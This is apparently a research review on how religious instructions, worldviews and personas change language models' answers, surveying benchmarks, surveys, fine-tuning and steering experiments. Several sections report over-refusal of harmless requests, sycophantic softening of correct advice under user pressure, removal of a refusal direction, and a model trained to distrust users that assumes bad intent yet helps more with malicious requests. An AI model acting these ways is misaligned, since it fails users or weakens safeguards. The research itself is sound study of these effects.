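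For each model, they compared 100 pairs of batches, of which 77 differed in their religious instructions and 23 had identical system prompts. The test detected 73 of the 77 changes in GPT-4o, 73 in GPT-4o mini and 76 in Claude Sonnet 4. It raised one false alarm among the 23 unchanged pairs for each model, about as many as a 5% threshold should produce. In a separate trial, they rewrote Grok 4's long, published system prompt to favour a conservative Christian worldview, and the test detected the change in all 37 comparisons.

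This shows that religious instructions reliably change what models write, but not that the new answers are good. If a model began every answer with "As a Hindu" and then gave its default position, the test could well report a change. Kröger and Barkett point out that even a typing error in a system prompt can produce a detectable shift. They also report the results for all 20 templates together, so we don't know whether "assume the beliefs" changes answers more than "answer from the perspective of". Their method could be adapted to test this by comparing the similarities for each template.

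### Telling the model what the user believes

*FaithfulBench* measures how good the religious answers are. It contains 555 dilemmas, each with passages from a tradition's respected texts and a statement of the direction faithful advice should take. The models answered every dilemma under three conditions: with no added information, with one line saying the user was a practising member of the tradition, and with a one-page guide to advising such a person. The user pushed back after the first answer, and the scores below are for the advice that followed, averaged over eight traditions, one of them secular.

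| Model | Faith not stated | One line | One-page guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.51 | +0.82 | +0.95 |
| Inkling | +0.48 | +0.79 | +0.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +0.35 | +0.69 | +0.88 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +0.09 | +0.54 | +0.91 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.42 | −0.12 | +0.37 |

Kadous and colleagues conclude that models mostly have the knowledge to serve these users but don't recognise them. The one-line results support this well, because the line contains no doctrine and the models must have supplied it themselves. The results with the tradition's guide are weaker evidence of this knowledge, because the judges used the guide too and the models had therefore seen part of the marking scheme.

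Even with the guide, Catholicism and Sunni Islam averaged +0.71, compared with +0.85 for Buddhism, Taoism and secular philosophy. Kadous and colleagues suggest that Catholic and Sunni dilemmas more often call for a binding ruling, which post-training discourages models from giving. They add that the Sunni scoring may be stricter.

The difference looks smaller once the starting points are taken into account. Treating +1 as the target and applying the earlier formula for inertia to the averages gives

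$$\frac{1-0.71}{1-(-0.03)}\approx0.28\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1-0.85}{1-0.45}\approx0.27$$

for the two groups. With the guide, the models covered nearly the same share of the distance in both, about 72%. The lower final score for Catholicism and Sunni Islam could therefore come from a default that starts further away, and needn't mean that rulings are especially hard for the models to give.

### Softened teachings

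A model can state a religious teaching correctly and still weaken it. In one dilemma, an employee planned to miss Friday congregational prayers for a weekly meeting and pray alone at his desk instead. Inkling, which hadn't been told his faith, explained that the Friday prayer was a separate communal obligation, but then told him "Only you can decide" whether to defer it. A reader would learn the rule from this answer but might mistake the rule for a recommendation.

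In a case that is harder to interpret, a practising Catholic who had to make medical decisions for a dying father consulted GPT-5.6 Terra. Assisted dying was legal, and the siblings favoured it. Terra's first answer was that the Church could not approve of it and that palliative care was the alternative to leaving him in agony. It also suggested calling a priest. The judge gave this +1. The user then asked Terra to set the faith aside and say what was sensible, and the score fell to −1 when Terra replied that if the father was competent and nobody was pressing him, his choice carried very great weight "in secular proxy ethics".

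Terra's two answers don't contradict each other, because the user had asked for a different framework and Terra labelled its second verdict accordingly. Kadous and colleagues treat this as a reversal because they judge advice by the faith the user professes. A priest would probably have refused to give the second answer, while a lecturer in medical ethics would have given both.

Simple insistence lowered the scores of all five models more than requests for a secular answer did, even though a user who insists hasn't withdrawn the framework. When the models were told the user's faith and began with a correct answer, they later abandoned part of it in 17% of conversations. In the transcripts that Kadous and colleagues compared, models given only the one-line description tended to keep the practical advice and drop the religious requirement, while models given the guide kept both.

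In *When AI Is Your Pastor*, Chao (2026) tested for a different kind of softening, in which a model treats a core Christian doctrine such as the Trinity as optional. Fourteen models answered 120 scenarios, Protestant in design, with and without extra instructions. Without extra instructions, the judges found this fault in 54 of 2,198 answers (2.5%). General guidance on reasoning, evidence and when to refer a user for help reduced the number to 38. But only about a fifth of the basic scenarios concern core doctrine, so the rate among scenarios where the fault can easily occur may be above 10%.

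The true figures could be even higher. Chao had GPT-5.4 rescore a sample of the answers while playing five reviewers, including a Southern Baptist, a Roman Catholic and an Eastern Orthodox Christian. These scores were lower than the judges' 92% of the time, by an average of 9 points out of 100. But this check depends on a model being able to judge faithfully as a member of each tradition, which is the ability in question. Human reviewers from those churches would provide a better check.

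### Disagreement within a tradition

The prompt "Answer as a Muslim" doesn't specify a school of law. *IslamicMMLU* (2026), a test of 26 models on 10,013 questions, points out that several valid schools can rule differently on the same act.

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine models know the differences between schools of Islamic law, using 718 tasks drawn from 38 legal texts and seven schools, four Sunni and three Shi'i. The best model was correct 68% of the time and invented material 21% of the time. Several others were correct less than 35% of the time. Six of the nine accepted more than 40% of the false premises planted in the questions. Putting worked examples in the prompt improved only two models by more than a percentage point.

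These results seem to conflict with *FaithfulBench*, where a line of text greatly improved the advice, but the tasks are different. Most *FaithfulBench* questions are about which way to guide a person, while many in *IslamicLegalBench* require exact knowledge, such as a list of the conditions for a valid contract. Models did worse on these than on some tasks that experts consider harder, where general reasoning could help. A model could correctly advise Yusuf not to charge his sister interest and still get the terms of a valid partnership wrong.

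Models' accuracy also varies between schools of Islamic law. Elmahjub and colleagues cite an earlier test on worship, FiqhQA, in which GPT-4o answered 56% of questions correctly for the Hanafi school and 37% for the Maliki. If a user doesn't name a school, a model will probably give the ruling that was most common in its training data. Elmahjub and colleagues warn that relying on a single source for religious opinions could create a "legal monoculture". A Maliki user might then get an Islamic answer that doesn't follow her school.

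Kadous and colleagues had a similar problem with Protestantism. Their first test used one guide for 100 scenarios from six denominational families. Average scores ranged from +0.79 for Lutheran scenarios to +0.32 for Methodist ones, and they discarded the test. They then had a language model use the authoritative texts of seven Protestant traditions, including Lutherans, Baptists and Anabaptists, to answer 50 pastoral questions. The advice was the same across traditions for 78% of the questions and differed in substance for 16%, mainly on matters such as oaths and the use of force. The final Protestant test contains 36 questions on which the traditions agreed, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle their disagreements.

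Even the 78% may be too high. A single family of models wrote all seven sets of answers and compared them. If those models tend to understate differences between churches, they would write similar answers for Anabaptists and Lutherans and then rate them as agreeing. Theologians from each tradition would need to answer the questions independently to rule this out.

Asking models to describe disagreement doesn't clearly help. Chao tested every model with general guidance, and again with added instructions to respect the user's tradition and explain where faithful Christians differ. On questions that divide churches, such as infant baptism, models scored 88.7 out of 100 with no guidance, 91.4 with general guidance and 90.9 with the added instructions. With the added instructions, invented claims about sources became the most common fault, appearing in 54 answers. Blurring the differences between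 Christian positions was not among the most common faults in any condition, but the judges were language models, which may fail to detect it. Kadous and colleagues cite a Catholic case study in which models turned distinct theological claims into general perspectives.

### Training a model on scripture

A prompt relies on what a model has already learned about a religion, whereas training can change the model's default position. After such training, the model may give religious answers to users who didn't ask for them.

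*Six Llamas* (2026), which the project page *Recent Work* presents as a study of the religious grounding of ethical logic, compares one original model with five versions of it, each trained on the scriptures of a different religion. All six answer the same 17 ethical prompts. The versions come from low-rank adaptation, a cheap method that leaves the original weights $W$ fixed and learns a small addition to them:

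$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ is $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$, then $B$ is $4{,}096 \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times 4{,}096$. The factor $\alpha$ sets the size of the addition. With $r=8$, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The model keeps most of what it learned in pretraining, including information about the other religions.

All the versions start from the same weights, so a difference between their answers can't come from the original pretraining or post-training, as it could if the models came from different companies. But 17 prompts are very few. In the worldview survey by Lopez-Sola and colleagues, two runs of the same model chose different options 13% of the time. At that rate, two runs of an unchanged model would give different verdicts on about two of the 17 prompts, and on five or more about 6% of the time. With five versions to compare, the chance that at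 least one would differ on five or more is roughly a quarter. Even a version that matched the original on all 17 prompts could have a true disagreement rate as high as 16%. Such a test can detect a large effect of training, but not a subtle difference between, say, Jewish and Christian ethics. Repeating each prompt many times would reduce the noise but wouldn't add any new moral questions.

A change in the answers could also come from the style of scripture. Training on old religious prose may lead a model to write about duty and judgement more often. That would be a likely explanation if all five versions shifted in the same direction, and a sixth version trained on Homer could test it. If the versions diverged in line with each religion's teachings, the content of the texts would be a better explanation. Further training can also shift a model's values for other reasons. *Recent Work* reports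 that fine-tuned models were generally more liberal than their base models. Researchers should therefore compare the scripture-trained versions with versions trained on something else, as well as with the original.

Even if training on scripture clearly changes a model's answers, it may not make them more faithful to the religion. The Torah says "eye for eye", but rabbinic law interprets this as financial compensation. A model trained only on the Torah could start to read such verses literally, which would make its answers less Jewish, while a model told to answer as an Orthodox Jew can draw on the commentaries it read in pretraining. To compare the two methods directly, researchers could give the original model such a prompt and have scholars score its answers and those of the trained version. They could also ask the trained version to answer as a member of another religion. Dierking and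 colleagues found that models trained towards one cultural principle could become unable to follow the opposite one, so a scripture-trained model might lose some of its ability to portray other faiths.

In *Weird-SFT Religious Behavioral-Attribute LoRA Adapters*, Tekparmak trains 27 adapters for a small Qwen model, each on about 90 first-person statements about diet, dress, prayer times, money and conduct. The statements contain no scriptural language and never name a religion or mention a value. If a model trained on them gave different answers to moral questions, religious vocabulary in the training text couldn't be the reason. However, the model might have recognised the religion from the habits and imitated its members. An adapter trained on equally strict but secular habits, such as an athlete's diet and timetable, would help to show whether the religion mattered or only the discipline.

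## Whether a worldview lies deeper than a role

A religion teaches what the world is like as well as how to live in it. Someone who believes that everything happens for a reason may take bad luck differently from someone who doesn't, whatever their jobs. Lopez-Sola and colleagues argue that language models also have such beliefs, in a functional sense, and that these lie beneath their personas. If so, changing a model's worldview could make it safe more reliably than changing its role.

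In one example, two assistants are equally helpful and harmless, but one believes people are good at heart and the other believes they are selfish. When a user asks whether to give another chance to someone who treated them unfairly, the first may encourage forgiveness and the second may advise caution, although both are playing the same role.

The idea of layers comes from the psychologist Mark Koltko-Rivera, who placed a person's worldview close to their basic motives, with persona and cultural habits further out. Lopez-Sola and colleagues apply it to models by analogy. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose instead, in *The Persona Selection Model*, that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. Characters in novels have opinions about the world too, so an assistant's belief that people are selfish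 could be as much a part of the character as its politeness.

A related disagreement is about whether anything other than the persona drives a model's behaviour. *are we aligning the model or just its mask* contrasts a "shoggoth" view, on which something else does, with an "operating system" view, on which the model only runs the persona and every decision goes through that persona. It suggests that current models are probably somewhere in between.

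These accounts predict different results when a model plays someone other than the Assistant. If the model's beliefs about the world belong to the Assistant, the new character's beliefs should replace them. If they lie deeper than the role, the model's answers to questions about the world should tend to stay the same, even when the new character would answer differently.

### The two surveys

The Primals Inventory measures "primal world beliefs", beliefs about the general character of the world. According to *PrimeX* (2025), psychologists spent five years identifying 26 of them. Lopez-Sola and colleagues used a short version with 18 statements, such as "Most things in life are kind of boring" and "The universe needs me for something important". Respondents choose one of six levels of agreement, scored from 0 to 5. The answers give scores for how safe, enticing and alive respondents think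 the world is, where "alive" means that events have a purpose. A fourth score, for how good they think the world is, combines 15 of the 18 statements. The human averages come from 5,171 adults, mostly Americans who chose to take part.

The worldview survey, based on Koltko-Rivera's work, has 42 questions with 119 possible positions. The questions cover whether people have free will, whether moral standards are absolute, whether nature has any awareness, and whether punishment should aim for reform or retribution. Some questions allow several answers. There are no human averages to compare with.

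Eight models took both surveys: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Each model answered every question ten times, without seeing its other answers. Paraphrasing the Primals Inventory changed its scores by only 0.15 points on average. This is good evidence that the scores are stable across wordings, though a few of the paraphrases change very little. One replaces "events are happening in order to help me" with "events happen in order to help me".

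### A bleaker world than people describe

The models agreed on 53 of the 119 positions in every run. They all described human nature as complex, people as equal and interdependent, and political systems as unjust, and their answers favored cooperation over competition. They disagreed most about whether morality has a source beyond human beings, whether the group comes before the individual, and whether tradition is a reliable source of knowledge.

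Some of this agreement comes from how the survey counts it. A position that no model ever chooses counts as agreement, so if all eight models choose the same answer to a question with three options, they are counted as agreeing on three positions. Some questions also include an option that few assistants would choose, such as saying that people with very different values "are to be punished or changed" rather than "are to be tolerated".

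On the Primals Inventory, the models as a group scored below the human average on all four scales. The gap was smallest for *Enticing* and largest for *Alive*. Claude Opus 5 came close to the human average on the other three scales, while GPT-4.1 nano had the lowest scores for *Good* and *Safe*.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues call this a darker worldview, but that description fits *Safe* better than *Alive*. A cheerful atheist would also deny that the universe needs her, and a model might give the same answer because it has learned not to claim a cosmic role. On the worldview survey, all eight models chose the option that life is fundamentally worthwhile over the one that we can only endure it.

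For *AI models' values are very different from most people's* (June 2026), The Economist gave the World Values Survey to 25 leading models and placed them on a map of the world's countries. The map's axes run from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a statistical method, factor analysis, derives both axes from ten indicators, including the importance of God, trust in other people, national pride and attitudes to abortion. Most models were in the secular, self-expressive corner, far from most countries but also far from one another.

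Each country's position is an average, so a secular liberal in almost any country could be as far from it as these models are. The indicators also include happiness and signing petitions, which concern the respondent's own life. A model has to answer questions about these as an imagined person or report a life it hasn't had.

### The pretrained Llama

To find out where the low scores came from, Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the Primals Inventory to a pretrained Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and to the assistant made from it. The pretrained model scored within one standard deviation of the human average on *Good*, *Safe* and *Alive*, and just below that range on *Enticing*. The assistant scored significantly lower on the first three. The researchers suggest that a model trained to anticipate harm in all sorts of requests may represent the world as less safe and less good.

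But a respondent who ignored the statements would score similarly to the pretrained model. Seven of the 18 items have reversed wording, so the points from agreeing with every item mostly cancel out. The table compares the human range with the scores for two ways of answering that ignore the statements, calculated from the survey's scoring rules.

| Scale | Human average | Human range | Random answers | "Agree" to everything |
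|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3.35 | 2.62–4.08 | 2.5 | 2.6–2.8 |
| Safe | 2.88 | 1.97–3.79 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Enticing | 3.83 | 3.06–4.60 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Alive | 3.01 | 1.86–4.16 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

Someone who always answers "agree" would score within the human range on *Safe* and *Alive*, around its lower edge on *Good*, and below it on *Enticing*. The pretrained Llama's scores follow nearly the same pattern. Its answers also varied more between runs than the assistant's did, and in a separate test with hazardous requests, 30% of its replies that a judge labelled safe were incoherent. So post-training may have made a human-like outlook more negative, or it may have produced an outlook where there was hardly one before. The individual answers would help to decide between these explanations, because if the pretrained model agrees both that the world is fascinating and that most things are boring,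 it isn't expressing a human worldview.

Even if the pretrained model understood the questions, the result casts doubt on the claim that a model's worldview lies deeper than its persona. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that pretraining may shape the worldview more than post-training does, which would help to explain why it lies deeper. Yet post-training also produces the Assistant, and in their comparison it changed three of the four scores. The bleak answers could therefore be part of the Assistant's character, which would be consistent with the persona selection model.

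### Four roles and a contemplative prompt

The researchers then used a one-sentence system prompt to give each model one of four roles: an AI agent, a philosopher, an ordinary tax accountant, or a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes. The roles hardly changed the Primals scores but had more effect on the worldview survey, where the tax-evasion role changed the most positions.

They also tried a 171-word prompt based on four Buddhist-inspired principles. Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, had proposed these principles for making AI systems safe:

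- mindfulness, or continuous awareness of one's own processes and their consequences;
- emptiness, the recognition that beliefs and goals are provisional;
- non-duality, which loosens the boundary between self and other;
- boundless care for the flourishing of all beings.

The contemplative prompt raised the scores for *Safe* and *Alive* and changed more than half of the positions on the worldview survey. The models more often answered that truth is relative, that nature is conscious and that all behaviour is determined, and less often that people have an innate tendency to evil or that achievement gives life its purpose.

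To measure conduct, the researchers used the 300 hazardous science requests described earlier and 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous. If $s$ is the share of hazardous requests that a model answers safely and $r$ is the share of harmless ones that it refuses outright, their combined score is

$$A=\frac{s+(1-r)}{2}$$

A model that refuses everything scores 0.5, and so does one that helps with everything. A prompt therefore raises the score only if it increases safe answers by more than it increases needless refusals.

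| Condition | Primals Inventory | Worldview survey | Safe answers to hazardous requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | No effect | Few positions change | Mostly unchanged | Little change |
| Philosopher | No effect | Few positions change | Mostly unchanged | Little change |
| Tax accountant | Small changes | More positions change | Moderate rise | Modest rise |
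| Tax evader | *Good* and *Safe* fall slightly, *Alive* rises | Most change of the four roles | Sharp rise | Sharp rise |
| Contemplative prompt | *Safe* and *Alive* rise | More than half change | Sharp rise | Little change |

The contemplative prompt had the best safety result, but the combined comparison included only four models: DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini and Grok. It excluded both Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol because they already answered over 90% of the hazardous requests safely, and Qwen3 because it wasn't tested on harmless requests.

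The prompt may also have worked because it included instructions to behave safely. In the fullest version that Laukkonen and colleagues published, the model must consider "What potential harm might arise from different responses?" and treat the relief of suffering as its foundational criterion. A model could follow those instructions without changing its view of reality.

Their pilot test offers some support for this explanation. GPT-4o answered 100 potentially harmful requests under each principle separately and under all four together, and also graded the answers out of 100. The full prompt raised the average from 59.4 to 74.7. Boundless care alone added 12.2 points, while emptiness, which comes closest to a pure claim about reality, added 5.2, which was not statistically significant. These gains don't reflect safety alone, because wisdom and empathetic tone made up 30% of the grade. A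 better test would compare a prompt that only asks the model to consider harm with one that describes emptiness and non-duality but gives no advice about conduct.

The statistical analysis also gives only weak evidence of a link between belief and conduct. Across models and prompts, larger shifts towards moral relativism went with larger increases in safe answers (a rank correlation of 0.66). This was the strongest of 39 correlations, and the reported significance level doesn't correct for that selection. The same shift also went with more refusals of harmless requests (0.53). The tax-evader role strongly increased both relativism and refusals, so it could account for much of the pattern without either one causing the other.

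### Models in conversation with themselves

Anthropic reported in 2025 that two copies of Claude, left to talk freely, tended to drift into expressions of gratitude and meditative language. It called this end state the "spiritual bliss" attractor. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with the Anthropic researchers Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, the interviewer says the state sounds a lot like Buddhism or Eastern mysticism.

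Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested whether such conversations change a model's answers. Two copies of one model exchanged 60 messages, beginning with "Hello!", under a prompt that let them discuss anything. The researchers then placed the conversation before each survey question or hazardous request. They generated five conversations for each of six models, and gave the Primals Inventory after each of the five but the worldview survey after only one.

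Scores rose on all four Primals scales, towards the human averages. On the worldview survey, models moved towards the views that truth and morality are relative and that nature is conscious, and away from mechanistic explanation. Several of these shifts also appeared under the contemplative prompt. The prompt that invited free conversation raised the Primals scores by itself, but the full conversation raised them further.

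Safe answers increased in every model with room for improvement. The increase was large in Gemini, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, smaller in Grok and marginal in GPT-4.1 nano. Grok also refused about six times as many harmless requests as before, while Gemini and DeepSeek refused no more.

Safety improved more after conversations that ended in spiritual bliss, but different models tended to reach different end states. The blissful conversations in this comparison came mainly from Gemini, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, and the others mainly from GPT-4.1 nano and Grok. Grok's sample conversation, for example, ended in the appeals stage of an imaginary lawsuit about a flood. If Gemini's safety improves easily after any long conversation, an effect of the model would look like an effect of bliss.

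Other research suggests that this confound is hard to avoid. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) found that when a model talks to itself, the conversation settles into a region specific to that model, and repeated runs return to similar regions. The end state can also differ between models from the same company. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, records that the most common topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and uncertainty for Claude Mythos Preview (about 50%).

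The best way to avoid the confound is to compare conversations within one model. The researchers began some DeepSeek conversations with an arithmetic problem, which kept those conversations from reaching spiritual bliss. Harmful answers still became less common afterwards. The researchers conclude that much of the effect may come from extended conversation itself, and less of it from the spiritual content.

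Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted differently, answering all 42 worldview questions in a fresh conversation but declining every one after talking to itself. In that conversation, it had expressed doubts about how well it knew its own nature, and it wrote, "I won't return to performing certainty about things I'm uncertain about". Its reply is consistent with the earlier conversation, but a survey that counts only completed answers would exclude it.

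### Resistance or irrelevance

One-sentence roles had a small effect on answers to the Primals Inventory, which Lopez-Sola and colleagues take as a sign that primal beliefs are more like stable dispositions. But most of these roles have no obvious bearing on the questions, as with the Himalayan tour guide in the moral questionnaires. Tax accountants, for example, presumably differ little from other people in whether they think beauty is all around us.

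An unchanged answer is evidence of inertia only if a person in that role would answer differently, and nobody has measured how accountants or philosophers answer this inventory. The tax evader role most clearly suggests a low opinion of other people, and it did lower *Good* and *Safe*, though only slightly.

A fairer test would use one-sentence roles with strong views about the world, such as "You are a monk who believes that everything happens for a reason" or "You are a detective who has stopped trusting people". If these roles moved the model's scores as far from its default as the scores of real monks and detectives are, the accountant role's small effect would show only that the job was irrelevant. If the model playing the detective still described people much as the Assistant does, that would be better evidence that the belief lies deeper than the role, provided the model could accurately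 describe such a detective's outlook when asked.

The surveys also measure change differently. Each Primals score averages at least five answers, so opposite changes cancel. If a role raised three of the six *Safe* items by a point and lowered the other three by the same amount, the score wouldn't change. The worldview survey reports each position separately, and if a model only slightly prefers free will to determinism, a prompt with a small influence can switch its answer. With 119 positions, some will also shift noticeably by chance. The same prompt could therefore seem to have a larger effect on the worldview survey even if it changed both sets of beliefs equally.

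Relevant text does seem to change the primal beliefs. Under the contemplative prompt, the standardised effects were 0.58 for *Safe* and 0.63 for *Alive*, which the researchers describe as medium. These figures need some caution because there were only eight models. If the measure divides the average change by how much the change varied between models, with the usual correction for small samples, the effects correspond to $t$ values of about 1.8 and 2.0, below the 2.36 required for significance at the 5% level. The evidence from conversations is stronger, as the rises were significant with each conversation treated as a separate case. Since the beliefs changed after 60 messages of friendly talk, context can affect them, although the word "accountant" may well not be enough to do so.

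### Changing the beliefs from inside

Prompts can't easily separate a changed belief from a well-played part, so some researchers alter the model itself. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, worked with three small open models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion. Where $\mathbf{x}$ is the model's internal activity at some point, they made one of two changes:

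$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{r}}(\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{x})\qquad\text{or}\qquad\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+c\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

The first removes a direction $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ associated with refusing harmful requests. The second adds, with strength $c$, a direction $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ that distinguishes text in which a model says it is conscious from text in which it denies this.

Both changes brought the models' answers closer to Americans' on 95 survey questions about religion, values, feelings, hope and freedom. Adding the consciousness direction had the larger effect. On a scale from −1 (no) to +1 (yes), the average answer on life after death rose from −0.73 to +0.53, compared with +0.61 for people. The models also reported having more control over their lives. Scores on tests of reasoning about other people's thoughts did not change significantly.

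These shifts occurred without any instruction to be religious or hopeful. But the models' 0-to-10 ratings of which things have minds don't support the idea that the change restored a human outlook.

| Object of the question | People | Model's default | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 6.25 | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 |
| Chatbots | 2.57 | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 |
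| Other natural things | 2.36 | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 |
| Technology | 1.86 | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 |

By default, the models' ratings were close to people's for everything except animals. With the consciousness direction added, the models rated technology nearly as highly as human beings, who received 7.11. Someone who thought machines had almost as much of a mind as humans would have unusual beliefs, even if their views on the afterlife were conventional.

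The added direction may partly represent a general tendency to answer affirmatively. Kim and colleagues note that it made answers more positive across the survey items, and people's answers to the three example questions are positive too. Ratings of human minds stayed flat even though they had room to rise, which is some evidence against this explanation. Kim and colleagues also caution that they haven't shown that claims of consciousness cause the other changes.

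In this experiment, changing what the model said about itself was followed by changes in what it said about God and the afterlife. Lopez-Sola and colleagues assign a model's beliefs about itself mainly to the persona. If the first changes caused the second, influence may run from the persona to the worldview as well as the other way, which fits poorly with a worldview that lies beneath the persona.

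Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, come closer to changing a worldview while holding the persona fixed. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on synthetic articles, reports and forum threads about how people use AI assistants. Two sets of documents described the same tasks, but one gave the users mostly helpful motives and the other mostly exploitative ones. Training on the exploitative set lowered the model's *Good* and *Safe* scores on the full 99-item Primals Inventory, and training on the helpful set raised them. In a second model, OLMo, the *Safe* score was 1.4 after the exploitative documents and 2.5 after the helpful ones.

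The training also changed the model's behavior. In a trust game, the model could send some of its $10 to a partner, who received three times the amount and could return part of it. After seeing a record of ten exploitative exchanges, the Qwen model trained on exploitative users sent an average of $0.08 to a person but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. Its distrust was therefore specific to people rather than a general caution about losing money.

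Kumar and colleagues then limited how far the model's internal activity could drift from its usual assistant persona, along a direction that other researchers had identified. The limit left the beliefs unchanged and hardly affected the amounts sent. This is the best evidence so far that a belief about the world can guide behavior directly rather than through the persona. But one direction can't capture a whole character, and the difference between the two trained models partly matched directions for roles such as saboteur and spy, so the training may have produced a more hostile character as well as a gloomier outlook.

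The gloomier model attributed bad intent to 78% of benign requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models, yet it gave more help with malicious requests than the original model did (0.27 against 0.03 on the study's scale of assistance). In Llama, post-training lowered the *Safe* score but made the answers to hazardous requests safer. A model with a low score on the Primals Inventory can therefore be more or less cautious, depending on how it came to have that score.

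## Whether an adopted standpoint lasts through a conversation

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers questioned a model soon after assigning it a framework or persona, but ordinary conversations can run much longer. Someone using a Bible-study app with a pastor persona may talk to it for an hour about scripture, a sick dog and a tax form, and the model could gradually stop answering from the pastor's outlook. Its answers could also change because of the user's arguments or a tendency to agree with the user.

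### Three ways for an answer to move

Suppose a model by default rates the wrongness of charging one's sister interest on a loan at 3 out of 10. When a system prompt tells it to reason as a Muslim jurist, it answers 9. A user named Yusuf then spends an hour explaining to it why he thinks interest exploits borrowers.

The model may lose the role, in which case its answers return towards 3 while the prompt is still in place. Yusuf's reasons may persuade it to give a higher rating whatever role it plays. Or it may agree with Yusuf because he is the user, which researchers call sycophancy. These possibilities would lead to different answers if someone removed the jurist prompt but kept the conversation. The figures in the table are invented.

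| What happened | With the prompt | Prompt removed | Yusuf then changes his mind, giving no reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role played throughout, nothing else | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Role lost | Slides from 9 to 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Persuasion | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Agreement with the user | 9 | 7 | 3 |

A rating of 7 after the prompt is removed is 4 points short of a full return to the default. The last column is also needed to tell whether Yusuf's reasons or his evident opinion made the difference.

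### Roles that fade

In an early test, *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) had 21 models play 60 characters from Tolkien's books or 50 famous people. Each character chatted with another copy of the same model, which played a human user. The topics had no bearing on values: a joke, a poem, a chess game, the battle of Hastings or a sentence with grammar mistakes. The character then answered a 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire.

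*Rank-order stability* is how well the characters keep their order on one value from one conversation to another. If Gandalf scores above Boromir on benevolence after a joke, and Boromir above Sauron, they should come in the same order after a game of chess. *Ipsative stability* is how well one character keeps its own ranking of values, such as benevolence above tradition and tradition above power. Both are correlations between two rankings, which one can calculate as

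$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of things ranked and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1.

If Gandalf, Boromir and Sauron all score about 5 on benevolence, 3 on tradition and 1 on power in both conversations, each has perfect ipsative stability. But if their benevolence scores are 5.0, 4.9 and 4.8 respectively after the joke, and 4.8, 4.9 and 5.0 after the chess game, rank-order stability on benevolence is −1. High ipsative stability with low rank-order stability can therefore mean that the characters have become almost identical. In this example, the model portrays Sauron poorly because it makes him benevolent.

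Mixtral was the most stable of the models at playing Tolkien's characters, but its rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after three messages to about 0.16 after 43, while its ipsative stability stayed high. Kovač and colleagues also gave Mixtral the questionnaire with no character and no conversation to find its neutral profile. The longer the characters talked, the closer their rankings of values came to that profile. This shift accounts for only part of the lost stability, because different topics also changed the order of the characters in different ways.

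Kovač and colleagues compare these figures with the rank-order stability of 0.66 found in a study that followed people from age 20 to 28, and conclude that the models were less stable than humans. I think the comparison measures Mixtral's ability to keep 60 characters apart more than any values of its own. When Mixtral played no character, its ranking of values had an ipsative stability of 0.84 across the five topics. Kovač and colleagues ran the long conversations with characters only on Mixtral, an old model by 2026 standards.

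One proposed explanation for why models gradually stop keeping to an assigned role is that the instruction becomes a smaller share of the text as the conversation grows, so the rest of the conversation outweighs it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews this idea and adds that sycophancy may make the problem worse.

A newer experiment helps to separate the two. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, steered three Qwen and Llama models towards one of two opposed values, while another model played a user who pushed for the same value or the opposite one over ten turns. They estimated the values from the assistant's internal activity, using a probe trained on text that people had labelled:

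$$A_t=z_t^{a}-z_t^{b}$$

Here $z_t^{a}$ and $z_t^{b}$ are the standardised scores for the two values at turn $t$, and $a$ is the value the models generally favoured by default (universalism over power, and self-direction over security).

When the steering and the user promoted opposing values, the value favoured by default prevailed in 39 of 48 comparisons. Whether the user or the steering promoted that value made little difference.

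In the most informative case, the system prompt and the user both promoted power. The smaller Llama moved towards power for three or four turns, but by the seventh it had moved back to universalism. Agreement with the user can't explain this, because the user was still arguing for power. The shift towards universalism from the first turn to the last was 1.15, compared with 0.18 when only the user promoted power, so the effect of the prompt had probably worn off. Reminders during the conversation kept this model favouring power, but they didn't reliably help in other cases.

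The probe is only moderately accurate, and Liscio and colleagues didn't check it against human judgements of the conversations. The return to the default also wasn't universal, as Qwen showed none when both sides promoted security.

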